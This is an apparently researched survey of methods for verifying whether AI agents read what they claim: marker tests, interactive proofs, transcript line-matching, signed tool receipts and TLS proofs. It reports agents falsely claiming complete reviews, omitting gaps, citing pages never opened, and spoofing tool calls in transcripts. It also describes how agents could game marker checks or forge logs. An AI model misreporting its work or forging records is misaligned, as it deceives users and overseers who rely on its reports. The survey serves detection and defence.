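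Carey used markers to find out which parts of web pages fail to reach agents. Her test has ten tasks and 20 points, 16 of them for reporting markers. Which markers an agent misses is often more informative than its total score. Two agents might both score 12, one because it never saw the content behind tabs on a page, and the other because it received nothing beyond a certain length.

A marker shows only that the agent saw the marker's own line. A random string in a source file looks nothing like the code around it, unlike sentinels, which a server can't tell from the other blocks of a file. An agent that knew what the markers looked like could collect them all with one search and read nothing else.

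Altered details are harder to spot. For example, the verifier might change a timeout in a configuration file from 30 seconds to 37. But an altered detail contains far fewer random bits than a string, and it could affect the review, since the agent might reasonably report the odd value as a defect. For a contract or a medical record, the verifier would have to alter a copy and make sure nobody used it for anything else.

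### Systems that generate their own texts

No published scheme appears to adapt possession proofs directly to the text in a model's context. The nearest cryptographic work is about training. *ZKPROV* (2025) links a model's response to the dataset the model was trained on, without proving every training step. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same order of events as the spot-query protocol. The trainer commits to the model's weights before the auditor chooses the test sequences, so the trainer can't adjust the weights to suit them.

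Two systems that question agents about texts are closer in form but have a different purpose. *Proof-of-Agentness* is for websites that want to admit AI agents and keep out simple scripts. Xu and Li built a private library of 40 report templates, 208 names of things such as compounds and receptors, and 291 questions, each with a function that computes its answer. For each challenge, the website uses a secret random seed to choose names and values, inserts them into a report template and calculates the answer from the values. The client receives only the finished report and the question.

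One challenge is a 624-word report on laboratory tests of six substances. It contains both relevant and irrelevant values, and an early conclusion that is later withdrawn. The question is which of two receptors, GABA-A or CXCR4, had the higher IC50, a measure of how much of a substance is needed to block half of an activity. The report gives 0.14 for GABA-A and 8.35 for CXCR4, so the answer is CXCR4. One script that looked for keywords near each other got 21 of 100 challenges right, and another that used fixed patterns got 4.

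Fresh random values largely solve the problem of prior knowledge, because no model can have learned them in training. A client can still guess when a question has few possible answers. For instance, it has an even chance of being right when asked which of two substances had the higher value.

*ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar test, designed to keep out humans as well as scripts. The client gets three narratives in turn, each with a question it has 15 seconds to answer. The later narratives refer back to earlier ones, so the client has to remember what it has read. In 20 trial sessions, Claude Code took a median of 7.1 seconds per round. The researchers conclude that agents complete the test reliably, but they recorded only 47 of the 60 rounds that 20 complete sessions would have had. At least seven sessions must therefore have ended early, and the paper attributes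 early endings to wrong answers.

Both systems test whether the respondent is an agent, or at least uses a language model, but not whether it read an assigned source. Because they supply the text along with the question, a client could pass every challenge without opening any of the billing service's files. Xu and Li acknowledge a similar gap in which a client uses a model to pass the challenge and then leaves the rest of its work to a script.

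The timings also suggest that a deadline wouldn't prevent late reading. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, the models took a median of 1.4 to 6.1 seconds to read a report they had never seen and answer a question about it. An agent that still had its tools would need a little longer to find the right passage, but some honest agents would probably also miss a deadline strict enough to stop it.

### A known chance of being caught

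*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) sets out when questioning a model can justify accepting its claim. In an interactive proof, a weak verifier questions a powerful prover that it doesn't trust. A correct answer counts as evidence only if a false claim would have a known chance of failing the check, however the model answers.

Their example is a conference schedule that a model says has no conflicts. Before questioning the model, the organiser lists every requirement, such as no speaker being in two sessions at once, so that the model's answers can't influence the list. If there are J requirements and the schedule breaks at least one, checking a requirement chosen at random will expose a conflict with probability at least 1/J. The organiser checks the model's answer against fixed records, so a persuasive explanation makes no difference.

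Each passed check adds evidence. Let q be the highest probability with which a false claim could pass one check, and let c be the lowest probability that the person checking does so correctly. A running total starts at 1, and every pass multiplies it by

1 / (1 − c(1 − q))

The organiser rejects the claim at the first failure and accepts it once the total reaches 1/δ. Zhang and colleagues prove that this accepts a false claim with probability at most δ, even if the model adapts its answers as it goes. For a schedule with 100 requirements, a δ of 5% and a person who checks correctly 90% of the time, the organiser needs more than 300 passes.

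The same calculation applies to the claim that an agent read all 240 files. If it skipped one, a question about a random file exposes it with probability 0.75/240, because the question must be about the skipped file and the agent must guess wrong. Even if the answers are checked without error, the verifier needs 958 correct answers in a row to reduce the risk of accepting a false claim to 5%. An agent that had read everything would almost never manage that with 95% recall, and would manage it 38% of the time with 99.9% recall. Rejecting at the first failure therefore works only for questions that an honest agent almost never gets wrong.

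Honest agents can also fail a check for reasons unrelated to their claim. In *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked agents to prove true statements to an automated verifier, often over several rounds. On 40 multi-round tasks, GPT-5.6 Terra made practical mistakes, such as misusing its tools or not following the protocol, in 45% of its attempts, compared with 17.5% for the stronger GPT-5.6 Sol. A verifier using spot queries should keep the answer format simple, or it may mistake such errors for a failure to read.

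The closed-book rate is also an average over the questions in a trial, so an agent measured at 25% might do better on other questions or notice clues in how the options are worded. Zhang and colleagues set a stricter requirement, that the limit must hold whatever the model does. A verifier can meet it by choosing the answer at random. Before the review, for example, it could pick one of four equally plausible timeouts and write that value into a file. An agent without access to the value would then have exactly a one in four chance of guessing it, however capable it was. This guarantee would cover only the line containing the timeout.

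Zhang and colleagues show that a verifier can also follow up on suspicious answers without losing the guarantee if it sets aside a fixed share of its turns for random checks. If half of the questions are random, each pass counts for about half as much evidence, even if the follow-up questions catch nothing.

Open-ended questioning without such checks has had mixed results. The paper reports simulations in which one model defended its answer while another challenged it and decided whether to accept it. On 513 difficult exam questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 32% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's wrong initial answers unchanged, but only 25% of its correct ones. When Gemini 3.1 Pro questioned GPT-5.5, it accepted 37% of the wrong initial answers and 73% of the correct ones, likewise unchanged.

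## The case for checking the transcript instead

Spot queries are designed for a verifier who can't see what the agent read. But when a company runs its own agent, the harness holds every tool result the model received. To find out whether the agent read file 88 of the billing service, the company can search those results for the file's text.

Checking the transcript takes less work than questioning the agent and is usually more precise. A search finds one skipped file out of 240 as easily as it finds 100, while a verifier asking random questions would need hundreds of correct answers to rule out a single gap. The verifier also doesn't need to know how well the model remembers or guesses. Because the transcript records the order of events, an agent can't pass by opening a file after it has written its report.

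*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) compares an agent's report to a portrait and its log to a mirror. The model writes the report, but the software that runs the tool calls writes the log, so a false report doesn't change the log.

### Matching lines against tool results

The verifier has to look for a file's text in the transcript, because the file's name or a command run on it doesn't prove that the agent read it. Listing a directory of 100 files gives the agent their names but not their contents. In one run that Smyth and colleagues describe, GPT-5.6-terra reported that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules" of a payments service. That was true, but compiling a file sends its text to the compiler, not to the model, and the text of 85 modules never reached the agent's context.

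Smyth and colleagues measure coverage by matching lines. Before the run, a program takes every non-empty line of every file, lowercases it, and removes punctuation and extra spaces. It keeps a line as evidence for a file only if no other file in the workspace contains it, which rules out a copyright notice that appears at the top of every file. A line that defines a function found only in file 88 is good evidence that the agent saw part of that file.

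After the run, the program searches for these unique lines in the tool results that the model saw. A file counts as touched if at least one of its unique lines appears. The program also calculates the share of all unique lines that appeared. Suppose file 88 has 300 unique lines, and the agent's search for "refund" returns three of them. The file counts as touched, although the agent has seen only 1% of its unique lines.

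### OverclaimBench

Smyth and colleagues used this measure in OverclaimBench, a benchmark from September 2026 that compares what agents read with what they say they read. It has five tasks, each with defects that the researchers planted in the files:

| Task | Files counted | Planted defects |
|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 |
| Review of a cloud infrastructure configuration | 100 | 1 |
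| Decision on whether to release a payments service | 221 | 4 |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 |
| Planning a software team's next sprint | 519 | 3 |

Eight proprietary models ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each task 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three tasks involving code, which left 1,140 runs. The prompts asked agents to explain how they had scoped their review and did not pressure them to lie. The largest task filled 76% of the smallest context window among the proprietary models, so those models had room to read everything.

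The line-matching program alone determined coverage. Claude Opus 4.8 then classified the wording of each report from an incomplete run, using a list of the files the agent had and hadn't touched, by whether the agent had falsely claimed a complete review, failed to mention the gap, or admitted it. When the researchers repeated this eight times for all 774 incomplete runs, the model gave the same verdict every time for 91.1% of them.

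| Outcome | Runs | Share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|
| Touched every file | 366 | – |
| Incomplete, claimed a complete review | 409 | 52.8% |
| Incomplete, did not mention the gap | 213 | 27.5% |
| Incomplete, admitted the gap | 152 | 19.6% |

Agents left their reviews incomplete in 67.9% of runs, and 80.4% of those runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The misleading share ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Grok-4.6 misled mostly by omission, leaving the gap unmentioned in 65.9% of its incomplete runs and making a false claim in only 9.8%. Claude Opus 5 always said whether its review was complete, but its answer was false in 59.0% of its incomplete runs.

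The same model can misreport what it read on one run and report it accurately on another. In a review of a payments service, Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read all 221 modules, "not a sample", when it had left 46 unopened. In a review of 240 proofs, it reported reading 74 line by line and named the 113 unread proofs in one folder as the main gap. The transcript confirmed that it had opened all 74.

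A second experiment tested whether delegation helps. Six models did the same five tasks in 1,200 runs, half with subagents required and half with them prohibited. Requiring subagents raised the average share of files touched from 86.9% to 97.3%, and the number of incomplete reviews fell from 342 to 195. But the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports rose from 80.7% to 93.8%. The total number of misleading reports still fell, from 276 of 600 runs to 183, because far fewer reviews were incomplete.

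The higher rate among incomplete reviews doesn't necessarily mean that delegation made agents less honest. A parent agent that receives only its subagents' summaries may have no evidence that one of them skipped a file.

Smyth and colleagues warn against applying their rates to all agentic tasks. They chose large collections with nested folders and scattered defects, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce overclaims. A review of a dozen files might produce far fewer. They also refined the tasks mainly by testing Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against that model. If agents are more careful when they suspect a test, the rates in comparable real work could be higher.

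### What a planted defect reveals

The planted defects offer another way to check whether an agent read something. Before the runs, Smyth and colleagues listed every line an agent would need to see to recognise each defect. They confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported the defect, that it stopped doing so once they repaired the defect, and that it needed every listed file. They could then compare the agents' reports with what had reached their contexts:

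| | Defect reported | Defect missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent saw all the listed lines | 83.2% | 16.8% |
| Agent did not see all of them | 1.8% | 98.2% |

Agents that had seen all the evidence were 46 times as likely to report a defect as agents that had not (83.2 / 1.8), so a reported defect is strong evidence of reading. A missed defect is much weaker evidence of not reading, with a ratio of only about 6 to 1 (98.2 / 16.8), because agents often fail to report defects they have seen.

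To use these ratios, a verifier also needs to know how often agents read the evidence. The published counts cover 3,420 checks, one for each defect in each run. Agents reported the defect in about half of them, which implies that they had seen all the evidence in about 60%. At that rate, if an agent reported a defect, a verifier can be 98% sure that it saw the relevant lines. If the agent missed the defect, there is still a 20% chance that it saw them.

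The 1.8% figure probably overstates how often agents report a defect without seeing any of the evidence, because it includes runs in which the agent saw only some of the lines. Four missed defects would favour not reading by more than 1,000 to 1 if the misses were independent, but an agent that is bad at spotting one defect is probably bad at spotting others, so the odds from each miss can't simply be multiplied.

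Finding a defect in one file is also weak evidence that an agent read the others. The agent that claimed to have read all 221 modules found three of the four defects, and the fourth was in one of the 46 modules it hadn't opened. In another run, Claude Opus 5 admitted to reading 74 proofs and found two of the three bad ones. A client who judged coverage by defects found would have trusted the first agent's false claim more than Claude's honest one.

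Across all runs, agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of defects, compared with 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted a gap missed even more, 76.8%, but their users knew the review was incomplete.

### Searching a collection too large to read

Some collections are so large that few users would expect an agent to read everything. *MExAS* (Zhang, Roth and Wolfson, 2026) asked agents to find every document that met a condition, such as medical papers reporting a particular drug reaction, in ten collections of between 4,600 and 291,000 documents. It measured how much of each document an agent was shown by searching the tool results for five-word sequences that occur only in that document. It calls a document "never shown" if none of its unique sequences appeared, and "mostly shown" if at least half did.

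In one task, the agent had to search 290,956 pairs, each with a statement and a passage, for statements that the passage contradicted. GPT-6.1-Sol printed 295 pairs, wrote rules that looked for clues such as conflicting numbers and dates, and ran them on the whole collection. It found 2,057 correct answers, but 1,523 of them, and 98.9% of all the documents, never appeared in its context. The rules were efficient but missed more than 80% of the correct answers.

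Searching with rules isn't dishonest, and a person would probably do the same, but the agents seldom warned the user that the search might be incomplete. The two GPT agents left that warning out of their final message in 184 of 200 runs on half-size versions of the collections. Claude Opus 5.5 gave it in 72 of 100 runs. It also found more of the correct documents, 81.9% on average compared with 62.8% and 69.6% for the GPT agents, mostly by dividing the reading among dozens of subagents.

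Agents often missed correct documents because they hadn't read them. When an agent's tools had shown it most of a correct document, the agent included that document in its answer 91% of the time. On three of the tasks, between 84% and 98% of the correct documents that the GPT agents missed had never been shown to them.

### Checking how the agent worked

A log can also show whether an agent followed instructions about how to do its work, which questions about the text could not. Shin asked six models to go through 50 files one at a time, but also gave them a tool that could process the files in a batch. With the default wording, no model complied in any of the 60 sessions. In each of its ten sessions, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed to the instruction and then broke it.

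These models date from 2024 and 2025, and small changes raised even their compliance considerably. When Shin added that the deadline was tomorrow, Claude Sonnet 4 complied every time. Removing the batch tool raised average compliance to 74.7%, and a single correction fixed all 30 sessions in which Shin tried it. A model could also break the instruction without leaving files unread, since a batch call that returned the full text would put all 50 files in the context.

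Shin argues that no one can reliably detect this behaviour from an agent's report. The argument uses the data processing inequality, a theorem stating that analysing data cannot add information to it. If a report is the same whether or not the agent followed the instruction, no reader can tell the difference, however skilled. In a test, nine people judged agents' outputs without seeing the logs, and the majority verdict was wrong for all 15 sessions in which the agent had complied. Language models judging the same outputs were right 40% to 53% of the time on average, while scoring the logs was at least 95% accurate.

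The theorem applies to someone reading a finished report. It doesn't rule out spot queries, because each answer is new text that depends on the agent's context, so it can carry information the report lacked.

### Claims about results

It is easy to check in a log whether a file's text reached the model, but many of the other claims agents make are harder to check. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) examines 339 claims from real programming sessions that agents admitted were wrong or unsupported after a user challenged them. In 69.3% of cases, the agent had overstated what its work achieved, for example by saying that a fix worked when it didn't. Only 3.8% misreported which actions the agent had taken. That figure probably understates the problem of unread files, because users notice a program that still crashes more easily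 than a file the agent never opened.

To measure how common such claims are, Yang and colleagues checked a separate random sample of 435 reports against the logs. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 reports (37%).

They also built a detector, using GPT-6 Astra, that compares each claim in a report with the log of the work before it. It caught 87% of the unfaithful claims, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model caught 60% when it had the same logs but was asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims. This kind of check therefore requires both the log and knowing what to look for, such as a test result from an older version of the program.

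Sometimes the log doesn't contain the answer. One agent ran a code checker but kept only the output lines containing the word "Checked", then reported "All clean". Its log showed that the check had run but not whether it had found errors. Yang and colleagues collected 395 challenged claims and could not resolve 56 of them from the records.

Finding the right text in the log can also give false reassurance. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) examined 256 numerical claims in research papers written by agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measurement or run. A check that only looked for the number somewhere in the files would have accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

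The stricter checker also checks whether the surrounding words identify the right result. Human reviewers could trace 78 of the 85 claims it certified to the correct source. But it certified only 23% of all the claims, and most of the rest were traceable too. A claim that doesn't match the log should therefore be examined more closely, not counted as false.

### Comparing citations with the browsing history

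For an agent that researches on the web, the equivalent check is to compare the pages it cites with the pages it opened. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (Gill, Ishmam and colleagues, 2026) includes this check in a benchmark of 110 tasks in which agents gather information online and turn it into documents, spreadsheets or slides. The benchmark's scoring programs inspect the list of visited addresses, because a model might otherwise answer from memory and add a plausible source.

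Singha Roy and colleagues give the most detailed figures on how often agents cite pages they have seen only in search results. In 45 of 65 reports, GPT-5.6 Luna opened none of the pages it cited. Claude Sonnet 5 opened none in 44 of 65.

To test whether reading the pages would have improved the reports, they also gave each model the full text of the documents it had cited and asked it to write the report again. The share of main conclusions that materially overstated the evidence fell from 29% to 23% for Luna and from 61% to 51% for Sonnet. When they also told the models to match their claims to the evidence, the share fell to 12% for Luna and 25% for Sonnet. Unopened pages therefore contributed to the overstatement, but providing the text alone removed only a small part of it.

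A list of visited pages can also make an agent look more thorough than it was. *Do Web Agents Investigate Before They Decide?* (Sakib, Haque et al., 2026) tested agents on moderation and refund cases where they had to find the page containing the decisive evidence. On the Wikipedia cases, most models visited about 30% of the required pages, largely because the first page loaded automatically. On the shopping and Reddit cases, agents more often went further but still failed to pick out the decisive evidence. In 12.6% of 2,424 runs, the agent's reasoning contained fabricated facts, such as details from pages it had never visited.

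### Where transcript checks fail

A transcript check can wrongly flag an honest agent if part of the log is missing. In one of the sprint-planning runs, Claude Fable 5 divided 519 documents among seven subagents, and together they read every line. A verifier with only the parent's log would have found little of that text. Missing subagent logs would often be a problem, since Claude Sonnet 5 delegated in 61 of its 100 runs on OverclaimBench and two of the open-weight models did so in 74. Each command-line tool stores subagents' records differently, so Smyth and colleagues had to collect them before they could measure anything. A customer of a hosted service that returns only a finished report can't collect those records.

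The log also has to show what the model received. If it stores tool outputs as they were before the harness cut them, the calculated coverage will be too high. Coverage can be too low if the agent saw a file in another form, such as a translation, because the original lines won't match. Smyth and colleagues give credit for text once it has entered the context, even if the harness later removes it to make room. An agent may therefore get credit for file 1 because it saw the file early in a long session, even if the file is no longer in context when it writes the report.

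OverclaimBench uses a generous rule that counts a file as touched once the agent has seen one line of it. Of the 366 runs that touched every file, about 40% missed at least one unique line, and 17.8% saw less than half of the lines. In one of the 366 runs, GPT-5.6-sol reported that it had read all 240 proofs after seeing 57% of the lines. OverclaimBench doesn't count this as an overclaim, because the agent had touched every file. The rule avoids unfairly accusing agents that searched the files sensibly, but the benchmark probably undercounts false claims of complete reading as a result. A company that needs every line of its billing service reviewed should base its pass mark on lines seen instead of files touched, since the same program already counts lines.

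All of these checks assume the log is genuine. In the Hugging Face incident, some agents spoofed tool calls in their own transcripts. A program that matches lines would accept a forged file read if the forged result contained the right text. The company that owns the files already has that text, so a bank that receives the company's log can't tell whether the agent read file 88 or someone pasted the text in afterwards, unless the tool results carry signatures that neither the agent nor the company could have produced.

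## The case for records the agent cannot forge

A log is good evidence of what an agent did only if the agent could not have written or altered it. An agent that can run commands on the same machine as the harness may be able to change the log, and agents have falsified records of tool calls. Figuera (2026) argues in *Notarized Agents* that anything that corrupts an agent's behaviour can also corrupt a log produced inside the agent's process.

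A company can get much of its protection against forged records without cryptography by having the harness write its log somewhere the agent can't reach. If the company trusts its own machines, that may be enough. But a bank that receives only a copy of the log needs signed receipts, which are meant to make later edits detectable.

### Message authentication codes

A message authentication code, or MAC, is a short value that depends on both a message and a secret key. To check a message, someone with the key recomputes the code and compares it with the original. If anyone has changed a single character, the codes won't match. An ordinary hash wouldn't give this protection, because an agent that altered a record could hash the new version. The secret tags in a storage audit are a kind of MAC.

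Anyone who can check a MAC can also create one, because both require the same key. A company can therefore use MACs to check its own records, but they are little use for convincing an outsider. A digital signature uses a private key for signing and a public key for checking, so the bank can check the company's receipts without being able to make any. The company holds the private key, though, so it could still sign a false receipt.

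### One receipt, from tool call to check

Basu (2026), in *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs*, describes a system called NabaOS that makes a receipt for every tool call. In the review of the billing service, it would handle file 88 like this:

1. The model writes a tool call asking to read file 88.
2. The harness runs the file reader and gets the text.
3. The harness hashes the call's input and its output. It puts both hashes in a receipt, along with a random ID, the tool's name, the time, the number of results and a few facts taken from the output.
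4. The harness computes a MAC for the receipt, using a key that the model never sees, and stores the receipt.
5. The model receives the text and the receipt's ID.
6. The model writes its report. It labels each claim as, for example, a direct result or an inference, and gives the ID of the receipt that supports it.
7. A checking program looks up each ID, verifies the MAC and compares the claim with the receipt.

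Basu gives this formula for the MAC:

MAC = HMAC-SHA256(key, ID | tool name | input hash | output hash | time)

If the agent cites a tool call that never happened, the checking program finds no receipt with that ID. If the agent reports five results and the receipt lists three, the program finds the mismatch. The receipts would also show that an agent claiming to have read 100 files had opened only 60.

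The formula leaves out the number of results, although Basu says the MAC covers it. In a system built exactly to the formula, someone with access to the stored receipts could change the count from 3 to 5 without invalidating the MAC.

Storing only a hash of the output also limits what a receipt can show. A verifier with a copy of file 88 can hash it, and a match would mean that the tool returned exactly that text. But if the file reader added line numbers or returned only the first page, the hashes wouldn't match, and the verifier couldn't tell how much of the file the tool returned. It is better to keep the full outputs alongside the receipts. The verifier can then use the hashes to check that nobody has changed the outputs, and compare their lines with the file to measure how much of it was returned.

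### How well the checks work

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 scenarios in English, Hindi, Chinese and Spanish. A third were correct responses, and the rest contained errors that Basu had inserted, such as changing "3 emails" to "5 emails". There were 200 scenarios for each of six types of error:

| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Citing a tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| Claiming that a search found nothing when it had found something | 91.3% |
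| Misstating a fact in a tool's output | 89.1% |
| Misstating the number of results | 87.6% |
| Presenting an inference as a direct result | 82.3% |
| Citing a web page the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Basu reports an overall detection rate of 91%, with false alarms on 4% of the correct responses and less than 15 milliseconds added per response. The best alternative, a classifier that used only features of the response, detected 68%. These figures should probably be treated as approximate. The six groups are the same size, so the overall rate should be their average, 87%, and none of the six rates is possible with exactly 200 scenarios.

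A false alarm rate of 4% could still be a nuisance if errors were rare. If one response in 50 contained an error, about two thirds of the alarms would be false.

The benchmark is also synthetic. A changed number is easy to compare with a receipt, but a real agent might write that it "reviewed the codebase thoroughly", which is much harder to check. The system relies partly on the model to label its own claims. Claude models followed the labelling instructions about 92% of the time, and open-weight models about 85%. The system can detect missing receipts and wrong counts without honest labels, but a model that labelled every inference as a direct result could often evade the checks that rely on labels.

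When an agent runs on a service that doesn't issue receipts, Basu's system fetches each cited page again and compares it with the agent's claim. This can expose an invented address, but if an agent cites a real page it never opened and happens to describe it correctly, the citation will pass. Only a record of the original fetch would show whether the agent opened the page.

### Keeping the key away from the agent

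An agent that can read the secret key can forge signed records. Coding agents often run commands on the same machine as the harness, so they may be able to read a key stored in a file or in the harness's settings. *Epistemic Guard* (Maxwell, 2026) puts the key in a separate program between the agent and its tools. Every call passes through this program, which signs a receipt for the result. The program removes the key from the settings it passes to the tools, and Maxwell recommends running it under a different user account if the key is stored on disk.

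The receipts show whether a call succeeded, ran but failed, was rejected by the tool before running, or was in progress when the tool crashed. Only the first outcome can support a claim of success. Maxwell triggered each outcome ten times, and the program classified all 40 calls correctly. It also detected all 200 receipts that Maxwell had altered.

This protection covers only calls that pass through the program. It works with tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting agents to tools, and only when they run on the same machine. If the agent has a built-in shell or file reader that bypasses the program, calls to those tools produce no receipts. In a review of 100 files, those calls could account for most of the reading.

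Epistemic Guard also checks the agent's reply. A small language model looks for sentences that claim a completed action, and the program then looks for a matching receipt. On 250 test replies, it caught 118 of 122 unsupported ones and wrongly flagged 13 of the other 128. On 60 replies from live sessions, it caught 25 of 26 unsupported ones but wrongly flagged 13 of the other 34. Some false alarms involved tools with unfamiliar names, and others came from the agent's honest reports that something had failed.

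A general-purpose language model with the same list of completed calls judged 48 of the 60 live replies correctly, compared with 46 for Epistemic Guard, but took about eight times as long. Signing makes the record hard to forge, but a program still has to interpret what the agent wrote, which is error-prone. The check also looks for claims that the agent changed something, such as sending an email or editing a file, so a false claim to have read 100 files might pass.

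### Who signs

The company that runs the agent may itself have a reason to lie. Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues (2025) note in *VET Your Agent* that developers have impersonated their own agents for financial gain. Whoever controls the signing key can forge a receipt, so who will trust the receipt depends largely on who signs it.

Several proposals for signed receipts are circulating as drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone can submit a draft, and each expires after six months. The two proposals below come from individuals, and neither is a standard.

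In the draft *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control*, Farley (2026) proposes receipts for decisions about whether an agent may use a tool. Farley warns that an "allow" receipt "records permission, not performance". A receipt showing that the agent had permission to open file 88 would be no evidence that it did. Farley also insists that a verifier obtain the public key separately, because a forger could otherwise sign with any key and include the matching public key in the receipt.

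In xkumakichi's 2026 draft, *Signed Execution Receipts for AI Agent Tool Calls (XAIP Receipts)*, the agent that ran the tool signs the receipt. On its own, this receipt is only the agent's signed claim. The party that gave the agent the task can add a second signature, but xkumakichi acknowledges that the two could collude or that one company could control both.

Figuera's protocol, Sello, gives the signing key to the service the agent calls. The service signs a receipt containing hashes of the request and the response, encrypts it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publishes it in a public log. Neither the agent nor the company running it can forge the receipt.

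| Proposal | Who signs | Who could sign a false receipt |
|---|---|---|
| Basu | The harness | Whoever runs the harness |
| Maxwell | A program between the agent and its tools | Whoever runs that program |
| Farley | The system that decides what the agent may do | Whoever runs that system |
| xkumakichi | The agent, and optionally whoever gave it the task | The agent, or both together |
| Figuera | The service that received the call | That service |

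Sello would suit the bank best, but it depends on services choosing to issue receipts, and Figuera admits that none has a reason to do so today. The service must also be independent of the company. If the billing files are on the company's own disk, the company's file server would sign the receipts, and the bank would again have to trust the company.

Missing receipts are a problem for most of these systems. In Farley's format, each receipt can contain a hash of the one before, so a verifier can detect a gap in the middle of the chain. But if someone removes the last few receipts, the rest still form a valid chain. Deletion matters less for claims about reading than for other audits, because it can't make an unread file look read. A dishonest company could still run the review ten times and show the bank only the receipts from the best run.

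### Proving what a website sent

Suppose an agent cites a web page, and the harness signs a receipt for the fetch. The receipt shows that the harness recorded certain text as coming from that website, but not that the website sent it. Very few websites sign their pages, so a verifier usually can't check directly where the text came from.

Nearly every website does use TLS, the protocol that secures web connections. TLS lets the agent's machine, but no one else, confirm that it is connected to the right website. Both ends of the connection hold the same secret keys, so the agent's machine could use them to produce a convincing record of a response the website never sent. The bank would face the same difficulty as with a MAC.

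DECO, a protocol published in 2020, and TLSNotary, an open-source project, prevent an agent from forging a website's response by dividing the connection's keys. The agent's machine, called the prover, carries out its side of the connection jointly with a verifier, and each holds only a share of the keys. The two use multi-party computation, which lets them calculate a result together without revealing their secrets to each other. The connection works like an ordinary one for the website, which doesn't need to change anything. Afterwards, the prover can reveal all or part of the response to the verifier.

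TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster method, in which the verifier passes encrypted traffic between the prover and the website and keeps a copy it can't read. The prover later shows that its text matches the copy by giving a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals only that the claim is true. This method assumes no attacker can redirect the verifier's connection to a fake website.

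TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) gives the time needed to prove a 1-kilobyte request and a 2-kilobyte response:

| Connection | Joint computation | Proxy mode |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | 14.5 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Mobile 5G | 10.4 seconds | 1.6 seconds |
| Fibre | 3.6 seconds | 1.0 seconds |

Joint computation is slower mainly because the prover has to upload about 30 megabytes before the connection begins. For a report that cites 40 pages, proving each fetch in turn this way over cable would require 1.2 gigabytes of uploads and take almost ten minutes, compared with about a minute in proxy mode.

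Proving a longer page need not take more time if the prover is willing to reveal the whole response. The prover can then give the verifier the key for the website's side of the connection instead of proving the text piece by piece. In TLSNotary's *The full-reveal fast path* (2026), the time stayed almost constant for responses from 1 to 51 kilobytes, the largest size tested. Revealing the whole response suits research agents, since most of the pages they cite are public. TLSNotary released a beta version with further speed improvements in November 2026. It has concentrated on TLS 1.2, and a roadmap from PSE, the group that develops it, listed support for the newer TLS 1.3 as paused.

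Anyone relying on the evidence still has to trust the verifier, because a verifier that colluded with the prover could vouch for a session that never took place. The bank can avoid this by acting as the verifier itself, but it has to take part while the agent is working. If it asks for evidence only after the review, it has to rely on whoever was the verifier at the time.

Some developers have decided that these checks take too long. TLSNotary reports that Peer, a payment service, moved its checks to trusted hardware, a protected environment that can confirm which program is running inside it. This cut the time from about 30 seconds to under one second, but Peer's users now have to trust the hardware's manufacturer instead.

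### From fetched to in context

A receipt for a tool call, or a TLS proof of a web page, shows that the agent fetched a source, but the harness may still cut the text before the model receives it. To show that the text was in context, the harness can also sign the full input each time it calls the model. A verifier can later check the signature and search that input for the lines of file 88.

*Memlineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) uses a similar idea to protect an agent's memory, the notes it saves in one session and retrieves in another. Each note has a signature that covers both its text and a hash of the model's input when the agent wrote it. The hash identifies the input without storing it, so a verifier also needs a copy of the input to see what it contained.

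Ouyang and Hou wanted to stop attacks in which an agent reads a malicious web page, summarises it and saves the summary as its own note. The note's signature is valid because the agent did write it. In simulations without live models, signatures alone stopped one of three types of attack. The full system stopped all three by also estimating which earlier notes had influenced each new one. That estimate comes from methods such as asking a second language model, so it can be wrong in ways that a signature can't. Signing the input can therefore show that file 88 was in context, but not that the agent used it.

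A company that runs the harness could also sign one input and send the model another. Grigor and colleagues address this by applying TLS proofs to the agent's calls to the model provider. The proof covers the request that reached the provider and the response that came back. They found that a call with this proof typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary call. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) proposes going further by having each step's proof also confirm the earlier ones, which would produce one proof for the whole session.

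Long contexts would probably make this slow. A request to a model provider contains a secret access key, so the prover can't reveal all of it and can't use TLSNotary's faster method. In TLSNotary's tests, partly hidden responses took about three seconds longer at 51 kilobytes than at 1 kilobyte. If requests slow down at the same rate, a context of one megabyte would add about a minute to every model call. The company could reduce the delay by proving only the call that produced the final report, but that would miss any text the harness had already removed and anything only subagents had read.

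### Valid receipts for false data

A valid signature doesn't make the data correct. Maxwell notes that a tool that failed but reported success would still get a valid receipt. In Basu's benchmark, 1.3% of the claims marked "Fully Verified" were wrong, mostly because the tool's output contained an error.

With tools such as shells, the agent chooses the command and can influence the output. A verifier has to examine both the command and the output before treating the output as independent evidence.

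A file server might also return last month's version of file 88, and every signature would still be valid. The bank could detect this by comparing the output with a commitment to the release it is buying. A web page that changes every day usually has no such reference copy.

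## The case for proving the computation itself

Signed records help only a verifier who trusts whoever holds the signing keys. Suppose the company rents its agent from a provider that runs the model, the tools and the logging. To save money, the provider could drop the last 50 files from the input or send the job to a cheaper model, then sign a record showing all 100 files and the advertised model. A TLS proof would confirm what the provider received and sent back, but not what it did in between.

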